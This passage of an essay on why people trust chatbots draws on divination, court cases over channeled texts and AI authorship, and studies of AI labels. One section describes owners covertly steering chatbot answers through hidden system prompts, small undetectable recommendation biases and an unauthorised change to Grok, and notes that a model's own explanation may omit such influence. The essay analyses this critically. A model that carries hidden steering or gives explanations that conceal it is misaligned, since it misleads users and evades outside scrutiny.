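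Other groups provide better evidence about the general claim. Hong, writing before Kelly's article appeared, judged that follow-up studies had mostly supported Festinger. Kelly cites several that didn't. After a failed prediction, a Baha'i group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that they recruited less, though the group still exists. When the world did not end on the date the Millerites expected in 1844, many left the movement, while others reinterpreted the prophecy and later formed the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

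Some groups survive a failed prophecy, but the idea that failure makes believers recruit harder has lost its most famous example. It is also uncertain how often groups survive. Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated the rate because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. If so, researchers were also misled by unreported failures.

Some of Martin's followers stayed in the UFO and New Age circles they had come from. They stopped believing her prophecy but still believed in the kind of source she claimed to have, much as a client may drop one diviner and look for a better one. Trust in a particular medium is probably easier to destroy than trust in that kind of source, especially when the medium names a date and everyone can see what happens that day.

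### Chatbots that are usually right

Hong suggests that the same framework can explain trust in methods that do work. He compares diviners with financial analysts, who may blame an unforeseen event when a forecast fails. Chatbots fit this extension better than the model's original case because their true accuracy on many subjects is far above 0.1, so much of users' trust in them is justified. But accuracy varies by subject, and a user may keep only one overall estimate of it.

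Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone asks a chatbot 100 programming questions and gets 98 right answers, then asks 20 questions about local tenancy law and gets 12 right answers. If α and β both start at 1, a single score for the chatbot is 111/122, or 0.91, while a separate score for tenancy law is 13/22, or 0.59. A user who relies on the single score will trust the legal answers far too much, because the programming answers raised that score.

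The Mambila spider diviners make a similar inference on purpose. Before asking a spider anything important, they test it with a question such as "Am I here?" and discard it if it answers wrongly. But a spider that answers at random will pass half the time, and passing shows little about whether it can identify a witch.

Keeping separate scores helps only if the user notices the mistakes. Broken code often stops running, but the user may never discover that an answer about a lease was wrong, and will then count it as a success. If the user notices only two of the eight legal mistakes, the separate score rises from 0.59 to 19/22, or 0.86. Friends who ask about the chatbot will also hear the inflated figure, because the user can't report unnoticed errors. The model therefore predicts that people will overestimate AI most on questions they can't check. Researchers could test this by asking users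 to estimate a chatbot's accuracy on different subjects and comparing the estimates with measured results.

Trust can also be too low. People enjoy sharing a chatbot's silliest mistakes, whereas a diviner's clients often kept quiet about failures. Hong and Henrich's simulated oracle never improves, but AI developers replace their models every few months. If a user saw an old version answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answer 19 of 20, a single score for both would be about 66%, which greatly underestimates the new version.

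Chatbot users have their own secondary elaborations, such as blaming an error on a badly worded question or an outdated version. These explanations are often true, and someone who knows the correct answer can check them by rewording the question or trying the newer model. A user who doesn't know the answer may keep asking until a reply looks right, as the Yi client does with the sheep bones. Asking a second chatbot helps only insofar as it makes different mistakes from the first.

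Ultrasound largely replaced the old ways of predicting a baby's sex because it was more accurate, although Hong notes that people may still think the older methods have some validity. Centuries of wrong predictions had not had the same effect, partly because nobody kept a full count. AI developers and outside evaluators do test models on fixed sets of questions and publish the share each model gets wrong. But they mostly use questions whose answers they already know, so a high score is weaker evidence of how a model will do on questions nobody can check.

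## Who answers for a text that no human claims to have written

A model's published error rate on test questions doesn't determine who is responsible for a wrong reply. Judges faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, when people went to court over who owned words attributed to a spirit.

### Cleophas and the architect

Geraldine Cummins, an Irish medium and playwright, would go into a trance and write more than 2,000 words in an hour and a half, which she credited to Cleophas, a follower of Jesus. *Favourite Cases* (Mathers, 2020) describes how the architect Frederick Bligh Bond attended the séances, took the pages away, punctuated them and sometimes added historical notes. When Bond published some of the pages in a spiritualist paper, Cummins asked an English court to declare that she owned the copyright.

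In *Cummins v. Bond* (1927), Bond argued that there was no copyright because a "psychic agent" had supplied both the substance and the form of the text. He also argued that the work needed his presence, that the spirit had addressed it to him, and that some details had passed psychically from his brain to Cummins's. His claim to have contributed details is hard to reconcile with his claim that the spirit supplied the whole text.

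Mr Justice Eve ruled for Cummins. He said that Cleophas had chosen a medium who could translate his messages into archaic but readable English, and he treated that translation as enough to make her the author. He added that she and Cleophas almost seemed to be joint authors, but that he had "no jurisdiction extending to the sphere in which he moves", so he considered only people who were alive when the work came into existence. According to *Ghost writers*, a law article on such cases, it also mattered that Cummins alone had physically written the manuscript. Eve did not have to decide whether Cleophas was real, because Cummins had done the work whether she translated his messages or invented them.

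### Questions for celestial beings

*The Urantia Book* began with a patient of the Chicago psychiatrist William Sadler. Sadler's circle believed that celestial beings, such as the Chief of the Archangels of Nebadon, were speaking through this patient. A small group called the Contact Commission asked the beings questions and arranged the answers into papers, which the Urantia Foundation published in 1955. In 1990 Kristen Maaherra, a devoted reader, began giving away the whole text on computer disks, and the Foundation sued her. Both sides believed that celestial beings had written the book, and Maaherra argued that it therefore contained no human creativity and that nobody could own it.

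The trial judge's 1995 ruling in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* rejected this argument because authorship need not stem from human effort, but Maaherra still won because of a problem with the copyright's renewal. The appeals court reversed the result and narrowed the reasoning. Schroeder (1997) agreed with Maaherra that copyright law does not exist to protect the creations of divine beings and that some human creativity was necessary, but found that creativity in the Commission's work. Its members had chosen and worded the questions, which shaped the order and structure of the papers. That made the book a compilation, which the law protects if someone selected or arranged the material with a little originality, unlike an alphabetical telephone directory.

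The finding was generous to the Foundation. Rhee (1998) pointed out in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* that the Foundation had admitted that the "personalities" determined which questions to consider and what to include. The trial judge had also found that the questions responded to papers that already existed. So by the believers' own account, the celestial beings did the selecting too, and the appeals court upheld the copyright by crediting humans with work they had disclaimed. The Foundation later lost the copyright in a separate Oklahoma case, where both sides agreed that the anonymous patient had composed the text and a jury in 2001 rejected the Foundation's grounds for renewal.

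### A voice with legal advice

In 1975 Helen Schucman told Judith Skutch, whose foundation would publish *A Course in Miracles*, that the voice that had dictated the book to her said "it must be copyrighted." *Ghost writers* reports that when her circle asked about registering the copyright in Jesus's name, they learned that a "non-physical author" could not hold one. They settled on "Anonymous", followed by Schucman's name in parentheses.

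The publishers sued a Wisconsin church that wanted the Course to be freely available. One of the church's defenses was that divine authorship made the copyright invalid. According to *Ghost writers*, a federal judge in New York dismissed that defense in 2000 because Schucman's editorial choices were creative enough to make her the author, and because dictation from a non-human source "should not be a bar to copyright" in any case. Techdirt's *German Court* (2014) reports that a court in Frankfurt reached a similar result in 2014, although the defendants pointed out that Schucman had denied being the author.

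The American copyright still failed, for a reason unrelated to the claim that Jesus was the author. In *Penguin Books USA v. New Christian Church* (Sweet, 2003), the same judge found that the circle had handed out copies without a copyright notice before the first official edition appeared in October 1975. Under the law of the time, this put the text in the public domain unless the copies went to a select group, for a limited purpose, with no right to pass them on. Skutch had once described people making copies by the hundred, but at the trial she said, "I was telling stories." The Circle of Atonement, an organization that teaches the Course, explains that the publishers kept rights in the second edition, but that these mainly cover the sentence numbering, which humans undoubtedly supplied.

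Sweet also noted that the foundation had licensed the book to Penguin for $2.5 million, though Schucman had wanted only a non-profit publisher. He wrote that if the Voice was behind her decisions, they "had distinct economic implications." People in all three disputes invoked the spirit in ways that suited their aims. Bond, Maaherra and the church invoked it to copy freely. The two foundations credited the words to a higher source but claimed ownership for themselves.

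### A machine as sole author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system called the Creativity Machine, which made a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. When he applied to register the picture for copyright in 2019, he named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

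The court reasoned from the wording of the Copyright Act. The Act bases the term of a copyright on the author's life, lets a widow or children inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. It also refers to joint authors' intentions, and the court wrote that a machine does not intend anything. The judges didn't treat any one of these features as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, were authors even where the law forbade them to own copyrights. But the judges concluded that the provisions together make sense only if the author is human. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal without comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The justices remain free to take up the question in another case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines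 to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) explains.

Much of this reasoning would disqualify a spirit as well. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so Cleophas's would have expired long before copyright law existed. The channeled books received protection because judges could give the copyright to someone else. A judge who doubts that spirits exist can quietly assume that the medium composed the words, and nobody can disprove this by producing the spirit. In Thaler's case, everyone agreed that the machine had made the picture, and Thaler had repeatedly told the Office that no human authored it in the traditional way. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and directed the machine, but the court considered it too late to raise the point.

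Applicants who credit less to the machine can get a limited registration. Elisa Shupe wrote a novel with ChatGPT, and in 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office registered her "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text but not the text itself, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. This is close to the *Urantia* ruling, which the Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites in setting out its policy on AI. The Office later registered an AI-generated image on similar terms, according to *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, since an applicant can list the AI's user as the author.

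That may be too optimistic for applicants who want to own the output itself. Jason Allen refined an image through more than 600 prompts and won first place at the Colorado State Fair with it. The Office refused to register the image, and Allen sued, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* describes. The refusal seems at odds with *Urantia*, where a few people earned a copyright by asking questions, and Rhee predicted in 1998 that the logic of *Urantia* would favor the users of computer programs. But the Commission's questions counted because they organized a whole book of answers, while Allen wants to own a single image. By this reasoning, someone who arranged a hundred chatbot replies into a book would have a better claim than someone who used a hundred prompts to get one reply.

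Religious groups now have to word their copyright applications carefully too. Welsh (2017), in *Copyrighting God*, criticizes a 2014 rule under which the Copyright Office will not register a work supposedly created by divine beings. The Office will still accept one inspired by a divine spirit. Plutarch's Theon relied on the same distinction, which can now decide whether an application succeeds.

### Where people shape an answer

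None of these rulings decides whether the people behind an AI system influence what it writes. A drawn lot is free of human interests once somebody has written the options fairly and mixed them. But Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, argued in the Taipei Times in March 2026 that a company can influence a chatbot's answer at five layers, from the choice of training data to the filters that check the finished text.

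A chatbot's advice on whether to rent or buy a home depends partly on its training data, which may contain far more pages by estate agents than by tenants. The developer decides which sources to include. Faddoul gives the example of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in 2025 to provide training data for his chatbot, Grok. If the people who then rate sample answers prefer confident advice to a list of uncertainties, the model will tend to give confident advice. When other models do the rating, they follow principles that somebody has to write. Faddoul reports that Apple changed its training instructions after Donald Trump's second inauguration so that its AI would avoid calling Trump's supporters "radical" or "extreme".

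More people can intervene once the user has asked the question. The company might use hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*, to tell the model to mention a particular lender. If the chatbot searches the web, a ranking system picks the pages it uses. Advertising gives the company another reason to favor some answers, and OpenAI announced that ads would come to ChatGPT in 2026. Outsiders can influence the answer too. A mortgage broker could publish an apparently neutral guide to buying a home, hoping that chatbots will find it and repeat its advice without naming the author. Finally, a filter can remove all or part of the answer. According to Faddoul, filters in Chinese chatbots censor every reference to the Tiananmen Square massacre.

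In May 2025, Grok began bringing up unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Grok's developer blamed "unauthorized modifications". Faddoul replies that such bugs are common and seem to agree with the views of Musk, a white South African. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show who ordered the change. Even by the company's account, someone with access to the system altered Grok's public answers without retraining it.

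That change was so clumsy that users noticed it, but a small one would be much harder to detect. Suppose two hotels are equally good, so a neutral chatbot would recommend each half the time, and the chatbot's owner adjusts it to recommend one of them 55% of the time. A million users would receive about 50,000 extra recommendations for that hotel. No single user could tell, because each sees one reasonable answer. An investigator who knew what to look for would need roughly 780 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

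### A partner that nobody speaks through

A chatbot is more than its owner's mouthpiece. The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026) that it is something new. In her account, a search engine only connects its user with the people who wrote the pages, but someone who asks a chatbot is communicating with the system itself, because often no human had thought of that reply in that form. She holds that the system can do this without understanding language, by relying on the intelligence that people put into the training texts and their questions, and that the user finds the result meaningful.

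Du Bois drew a similar conclusion from divination, but a verse chosen by placing a finger on the Ram Shalaka's grid isn't adjusted to the question, whereas a chatbot's reply is made for the person asking. Esposito's weakest claim is that the system understands nothing, which is hard to maintain about models that prove new theorems. The argument doesn't really need that claim, because a reply can inform or persuade someone without any person having meant it, whatever the model understands.

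Esposito also explains why no one person's intention lies behind an answer. The people who wrote the training data, the users who write prompts and the people who fine-tune the model all guide the answer, but they don't coordinate. In one case, fine-tuning meant to produce racially balanced images led a system to draw dark-skinned Nazi officials. Presumably nobody at the company wanted those pictures, though its staff made the choices that led to them. People's interests can therefore affect a text that expresses nobody's position, which is a large part of why the role of principal remains unsettled for chatbots.

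### Whom readers name

Readers rarely pick the people who built the system as the author of a text. In *Revisiting computer authorship*, Henrickson and Leppänen (2026) compared two rounds of the same online survey, completed by 500 people in 2017–18 and 200 people in 2024–25. Participants read a 243-word report on Finnish local elections, signed "Valtteri", and said who its author was. They could revise their answer after learning that Valtteri was a bot and that a man called John Smith had translated the party names, and again after learning that a research team had developed the bot.

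| Author named after learning about the research team | 2017–18 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Valtteri, the bot | 37.2% | 35% |
| The research team | 17.8% | 7% |
| John Smith | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Not possible to say | 27.4% | 38% |
| Other | 16% | 16.5% |

One participant compared the team to a pen company, which nobody calls the author of what people write with its pens. Another wrote that their parents had developed them but were not authors of their writing. When the survey revealed who had funded the project, hardly anyone chose the funders.

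These participants don't represent the public. More than half of those in the later survey had doctorates, compared with about 30% in the earlier one. But that difference probably doesn't explain why fewer people named the team, because the team's share in the final round fell in both education groups. It fell from 17.8% to 8.9% among people with a master's degree or doctorate, and from 18.5% to 3.1% among the rest, though the later survey had only 32 people in the second group.

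Most participants seem to have answered who composed the text, and the pen comparison is reasonable for that question. The comparison works less well for responsibility, because a pen company can't make its customers' letters recommend a particular hotel. Some participants noticed this difference and cared more about identifying the author of an opinion piece than of a story or poem, since somebody should be accountable for the opinions.

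### Influence without reasons

A columnist who praises a hotel has to sign the column, and readers can ask whether the hotel paid for it. A user can also ask a chatbot why it recommended the hotel and get a fluent explanation. But the model generates that explanation the same way it generated the recommendation, so the explanation may leave out a hidden instruction or a training bias that affected both. Whoever wrote the instruction or chose the data isn't part of the conversation, so they can influence millions of readers without giving any of them a reason.

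Owners may also try to blame the system. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the bot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Henrickson and Leppänen note that the argument failed. Like Eve's ruling, this one set aside the supposed speaker in favor of a party that the law could reach. It also shows that responsibility doesn't depend on copyright, since the airline had to answer for sentences that perhaps nobody could have owned.

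This remedy works when somebody receives a false statement, discovers the mistake and complains. The hotel guests have nothing to complain about, because each recommendation was reasonable and only the overall pattern was unfair. To hold the owner accountable, somebody would have to see the instructions or collect hundreds of answers. Companies could disclose more about the instructions and the answers, but at present outsiders often have no reason to look for the bias unless they already suspect it.

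## What happens to credibility when a text is labelled as AI-written

Someone who reads a chatbot's hotel recommendation can't see who shaped it, but a publisher can at least state that a chatbot wrote it. To test the effect of such a label by itself, researchers give everyone the same text, randomly assign the source label each reader sees, and compare the average ratings. Since the text is identical, any consistent difference must come from the label. This is the most direct test of whether non-human authorship adds authority.

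*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022) tested two opposing views of AI-written news and reached the conclusion in its title. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, by the same researchers, describes both views. Some readers expect a machine without bias or emotion to be more accurate, while others distrust anything that lacks empathy and moral judgment. Boyer's theory might suggest the opposite result, that an AI label will help, because a program has no stake in disputes between neighbors.

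### One extra sentence under a news article

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample: 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through random postal addresses. In mid-2024, they were shown an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half saw a version ending with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The rest saw no label.

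The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income and general concern about online misinformation hardly changed. Every participant was given an article, so the study can't show how much the article itself persuaded people. A 2026 paper by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reports in its title that AI labels do not reduce messages' persuasive effects.

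Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in newsrooms. This reduced the label's penalty by 0.160, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to increase the penalty. Since the penalty averaged 0.163 across all participants, it must have been about 0.24 without the explanation and 0.08 with it. More than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the penalty may have been a reaction to unfamiliar technology. If so, the penalty has probably shrunk since 2024.

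The experiment also comes close to testing Boyer's idea. Some participants read a one-sided article promoting basic income, and others read a balanced version. If an AI label frees a text from the suspicion that its author wants something, it should do less harm to the one-sided version. The label's effect on perceived accuracy did not differ between the two versions. The label did reduce the loss of interest caused by one-sided writing, but the researchers hadn't predicted this, and one such result among many could be chance. The unlabeled version also didn't name a human author with something to gain. A fairer test would credit the same praise of a mortgage either to the lender's salesman or to an AI, but none of the experiments described here did this.

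### What a human label adds

When people rate a text higher under a human label than under an AI label, either label could be causing the difference. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by including a group that saw no label. They gave 505 people in the United States a brief introduction to logical fallacies, then asked them to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. For example, one commenter argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label at all. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted the commenter.

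| Label | Rated logic of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Here the AI label did not lower ratings compared with no label, while the human label made bad arguments look much better. The labels made hardly any difference for sound comments. People who saw either of the first two labels in the table finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they read less critically. The labels had little effect on three language models that rated the same comments.

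Readers who saw no label behaved like those who saw the AI label. If readers assume a human author by default, as Bajohr claims, they should have behaved like those who saw the human label. Perhaps by January 2026 many readers no longer took a human author for granted. Or perhaps an explicit human label works as a recommendation, because people don't normally point out that an author is human. The gap of 0.82 between the human and AI labels is also about five times the effect that Wang and colleagues found. This may be partly because participants saw the label repeatedly for half an hour, rather than once at the end of an article, but the result needs a replication.

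Outside experiments, readers often have to guess whether AI wrote a text, and they guess badly. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites experiments in which people detected AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. Dibia also examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% of them raised the suspicion of AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't exist, but others used "AI-generated" to call the writing shallow. Those readers seem to have judged the text first and then attributed it to AI, whereas labelling experiments measure how the attribution affects the judgment.

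### When the writing outweighs the label

Some researchers have deliberately mislabeled texts to compare the effect of the label with that of the writing. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health questions from medical professionals and from the language model GPT-4, then labeled half of each kind truthfully and half falsely. In their online survey, 142 people, most of them under 35, each rated six answers.

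Trust averaged 4.04 out of 5 for answers labelled as written by "human professionals" and 3.82 for those labelled as AI-written. The actual author made less difference, and GPT-4's answers scored higher (3.97) than the professionals' (3.89). Trust was highest for GPT-4's answers under the professional label (4.07) and lowest for the professionals' answers under the AI label (3.76).

But the label "human professionals" indicates training as well as species. Readers might well have found a text labelled as AI-written more credible than one credited to "a stranger on a forum". One participant trusted professionals more because they have "moral and professional obligations" not to misinform people. In Goffman's terms, this participant wanted a principal, somebody who stands behind the words.

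Ratings of relationship advice depended more on whether a person or an AI wrote it than on how it was labelled. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, compared human-written and GPT-4-written advice to a friend facing a breakup. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI-written advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58. When both were labelled correctly, the AI-written advice scored 3.91 and the human advice 3.64. The label's effect fell short of the strict threshold the researchers set for counting a result.

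That last finding is open to doubt because 288 of the 931 original participants failed a check on whether they remembered their instructions, which included who had supposedly written the advice. Festor and colleagues excluded them, then ran a second experiment with 500 participants that repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60, as well as ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions. Readers still preferred the AI-written advice under both labels, and the 0.59 difference between AI and human writing was nearly twice the label's effect.

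So people preferred AI advice whatever the label in the ranking, but not in the scores. The comparison also depends on which texts were chosen. Festor and colleagues had picked the 50 pieces from each source that earlier readers thought most human, so the AI advice was unusually easy to mistake for a person's.

Readers of science news may care even less about who wrote a text. Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, combined experiments with surveys in Germany and found little difference in credibility between AI and human authors. Telling readers about AI's strengths or limitations hardly changed their judgments either. Henestrosa interprets this as indifference to authorship. According to Wang and colleagues, one of those experiments found that credibility fell when an article had a positive or negative slant, particularly under an AI label, but they did not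 see this pattern with their own one-sided article.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues could detect an effect of 4% of the scale because they had thousands of participants, and a study with a few hundred might miss it. Festor and colleagues found a clearer effect after making the label harder to overlook. A small penalty that grows when people notice the label and shrinks as they get used to AI would fit most of the evidence, but not the much larger gap Nahar and colleagues found between human and AI labels. None of the studies found that an AI label made a text much more credible than a human label or no label.

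### The person who admits using AI

A label can also change how people see the sender of a text. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments, on tasks from routine communication to art, to test whether people are trusted less when they disclose that they used AI. Ober (2025), in a report from their university titled *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, counts more than 5,000 participants, though Dibia gives more than 3,000.

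Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in every case they tested. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Adding that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it, did not prevent the loss. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Trust fell even further when the AI user stayed silent and somebody else exposed it.

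These percentages measure trust in a person, so they can't be compared with the ratings of a news article. They do show a contrast with mediums such as Joseph Smith and Helen Schucman, who gained authority for their texts by saying that the words came from elsewhere. The designer loses trust by saying the same thing. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to perceived legitimacy, meaning whether others consider the conduct proper. A client who pays for a designer's skill may feel cheated to learn that a program did part of the work, especially since the client could have used the program too. Smith's followers could not have translated the plates themselves, and they thought more highly of God than of Smith. Crediting a text to another source therefore seems to raise its standing only when the audience ranks that source above the person who presents the text.

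### The same nonsense from a scientist and a guru

If a source's rank matters more than whether it is human, two human sources of different rank should also produce different ratings. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 10,195 people in 24 countries. Participants read two impressive-sounding but meaningless statements, one randomly attributed to a scientist, pictured with a chalkboard, and the other to a spiritual guru, pictured with stars.

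On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's. The gap varied in size but favored the scientist in every country. It narrowed by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity. At that rate, it would close only for extremely religious people, more than three standard deviations above average. Hoogeveen and colleagues call this deference to scientists the *Einstein effect*, because people accept that *E* = *mc*² without understanding what it means. They had expected the two sources to be rated equally credible overall.

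Participants may have been less credulous than the result suggests, because the most common answer was the midpoint of the scale, which may simply mean "I can't tell". Still, 76% rated the scientist's statement at the midpoint or higher, compared with 55% for the guru's. The scientist and the guru differed in name, face and background as well as profession, so the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the gap. The photographs actually showed the physicist Enrico Fermi and the New Age writer José Argüelles, though hardly anyone seems to have recognized them.

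Readers who see the label "AI" may picture a scientific instrument or something closer to a guru, and an experiment that prints only "AI" doesn't control which one they picture.

### Why obscurity can help a trusted source

Hoogeveen and colleagues chose meaningless statements partly because of the *guru effect* proposed by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, in which people sometimes value a statement from a credible source *because* they can't understand it. Readers can tell when a clearly stated idea is ordinary. But when a sentence baffles readers who already trust the speaker, they may assume it has a point and take its difficulty as a sign of depth.

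An example with invented numbers shows why this works only for some speakers. Suppose a reader believes that great thinkers are obscure 60% of the time, ordinary teachers 20% and frauds 80%. The reader reads one obscure sentence and revises their opinion of the speaker.

| The speaker is | Trusted speaker, before | Trusted speaker, after | Unknown speaker, before | Unknown speaker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
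| A great thinker | 50% | 70% | 5% | 6% |
| An ordinary teacher | 45% | 21% | 45% | 17% |
| A fraud | 5% | 9% | 50% | 77% |

The same sentence improves the trusted speaker's reputation and ruins the stranger's. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the reader's belief that great thinkers are often obscure, which may come from other gurus. The chance that the trusted speaker is a fraud has also nearly doubled, which an admirer will easily overlook.

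The Einstein study doesn't test Sperber's idea, because it included no clear statements for comparison. To test it, researchers would have to credit both clear and obscure statements to trusted and untrusted speakers and see whether obscurity helps only the trusted ones.

If Sperber is right, the effect should be stronger for Delphi's riddles or a difficult page of *A Course in Miracles* than for most chatbot answers, which are easy to read. Some participants in Sun and colleagues' study trusted AI more because it used simpler words than a professional would. Keane and Tewari argue that opacity gives chatbots authority, but they mean that nobody can follow how the system works, which can be true even when its answers are clear.

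### AI beside astrology

The anthropologist Christophe Lazaro has described AI as "artificial divination". Lee (2024) quotes the phrase in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* as background to an experiment. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. Each participant then received predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology and personality psychology. The predictions were all fictitious, and were favorable for half of the participants and unfavorable for the other half.

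On a seven-point scale, people rated astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than AI ones, about the same gap as between the guru and the scientist. They rated predictions from personality psychology about as valid as the AI ones. Whether a prediction was favorable mattered more than its source. Unfavorable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favorable ones, so people might find a favorable horoscope more valid than an unfavorable AI prediction.

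People who found the astrological predictions convincing also tended to find the AI ones convincing, even after Lee and colleagues allowed for age, education, gullibility and attitudes to AI. People who believed more strongly in the paranormal tended to rate the AI predictions higher. Someone 20 points above average on the paranormal scale, which runs from 15 to 95, rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. A more analytic style of thinking made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues call this pattern "rational superstition", meaning belief that comes more from intuition and mental shortcuts than from critical evaluation.

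The evidence doesn't fully support that name. Participants rated all three sources on the same scales in one sitting, and some people rate everything generously, which alone would make the scores correlate. Ratings of AI were in fact linked more strongly to ratings of the personality predictions than to ratings of astrology. Participants also had some reason to believe the AI prediction, since they had just played a game that a real program could have analyzed, and nobody had told them that none had. The correlation with paranormal belief is harder to explain away, though a trusting temperament could produce both. The study supports the conclusion that the same person can trust both AI and horoscopes, but it doesn't show that people trust them for the same reasons.

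### One labeled passage and a daily habit

An AI label can surprise someone reading the news, but a chatbot's user already knows that an AI wrote the text. The user chose to open the program and type a question, and may have done so many times before. In most of these experiments, researchers picked the text and readers only rated it. Yeats, by contrast, spent years putting his own questions to his wife's automatic script.

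People can also give a source a low rating and still use it habitually, because they weigh trust against cost. In Hong and Henrich's model, someone consults a diviner when the expected benefit exceeds the price. Suppose a good answer is worth 100 to you, and you expect a doctor to give one 90% of the time and a chatbot 80%. Seeing the doctor costs 30 in time and money, while the chatbot costs almost nothing. The doctor is worth 90 − 30 = 60 to you and the chatbot about 80, so you would keep choosing the chatbot even while telling researchers that you trust doctors more.

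Festor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on emotional support in which people chose to wait significantly longer for a human's reply when they could have had an AI's immediately. The participants apparently wanted a person's attention as well as good advice. For a question about a tax form, most people would probably take the AI's immediate answer.

To study the habit, researchers would have to give everyone the same system, let them bring their own questions for several weeks, and tell some of them that trained staff were writing the replies. They could then count how often people came back and how often they acted on the answers, including wrong ones. The deception would be hard to keep up because no staff could answer so fast. It would be easier to tell everyone they were consulting a machine, but call it a "research tool" for one group and an "oracle" for another, with identical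 answers from both.

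## Why people follow AI answers, including wrong ones

An AI label tends to lower readers' trust in a text slightly or make no difference, yet about half of US adults use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about a quarter use a chatbot daily and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. Four in ten expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, far more than expect a positive one. Adults under 30 stand out for both chatbot use and pessimism about AI, so the users and the pessimists overlap at least partly.

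Many users want information or advice. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information. One adult in ten uses them for emotional support, and the share is one in five among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Most ChatGPT messages ask for information or practical guidance, according to a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, cited by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* However, Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% had asked chatbots about the elections.

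The contrast between people's attitudes to AI and their experience of using it is sharpest in medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults are uncomfortable with AI being part of tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. But *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), which draws on a survey from the same week, reports that nearly everyone who consults a chatbot about health finds the information helpful. These findings are compatible, because people may dislike a clinic's use of AI and still want to ask a chatbot about their own lab results. People who found chatbots useless have also presumably stopped asking, and those who continue often can't check whether a helpful answer was correct.

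### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details that most people don't remember, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer wrongly. Some participants could consult the model and others couldn't, but everyone could decline to answer.

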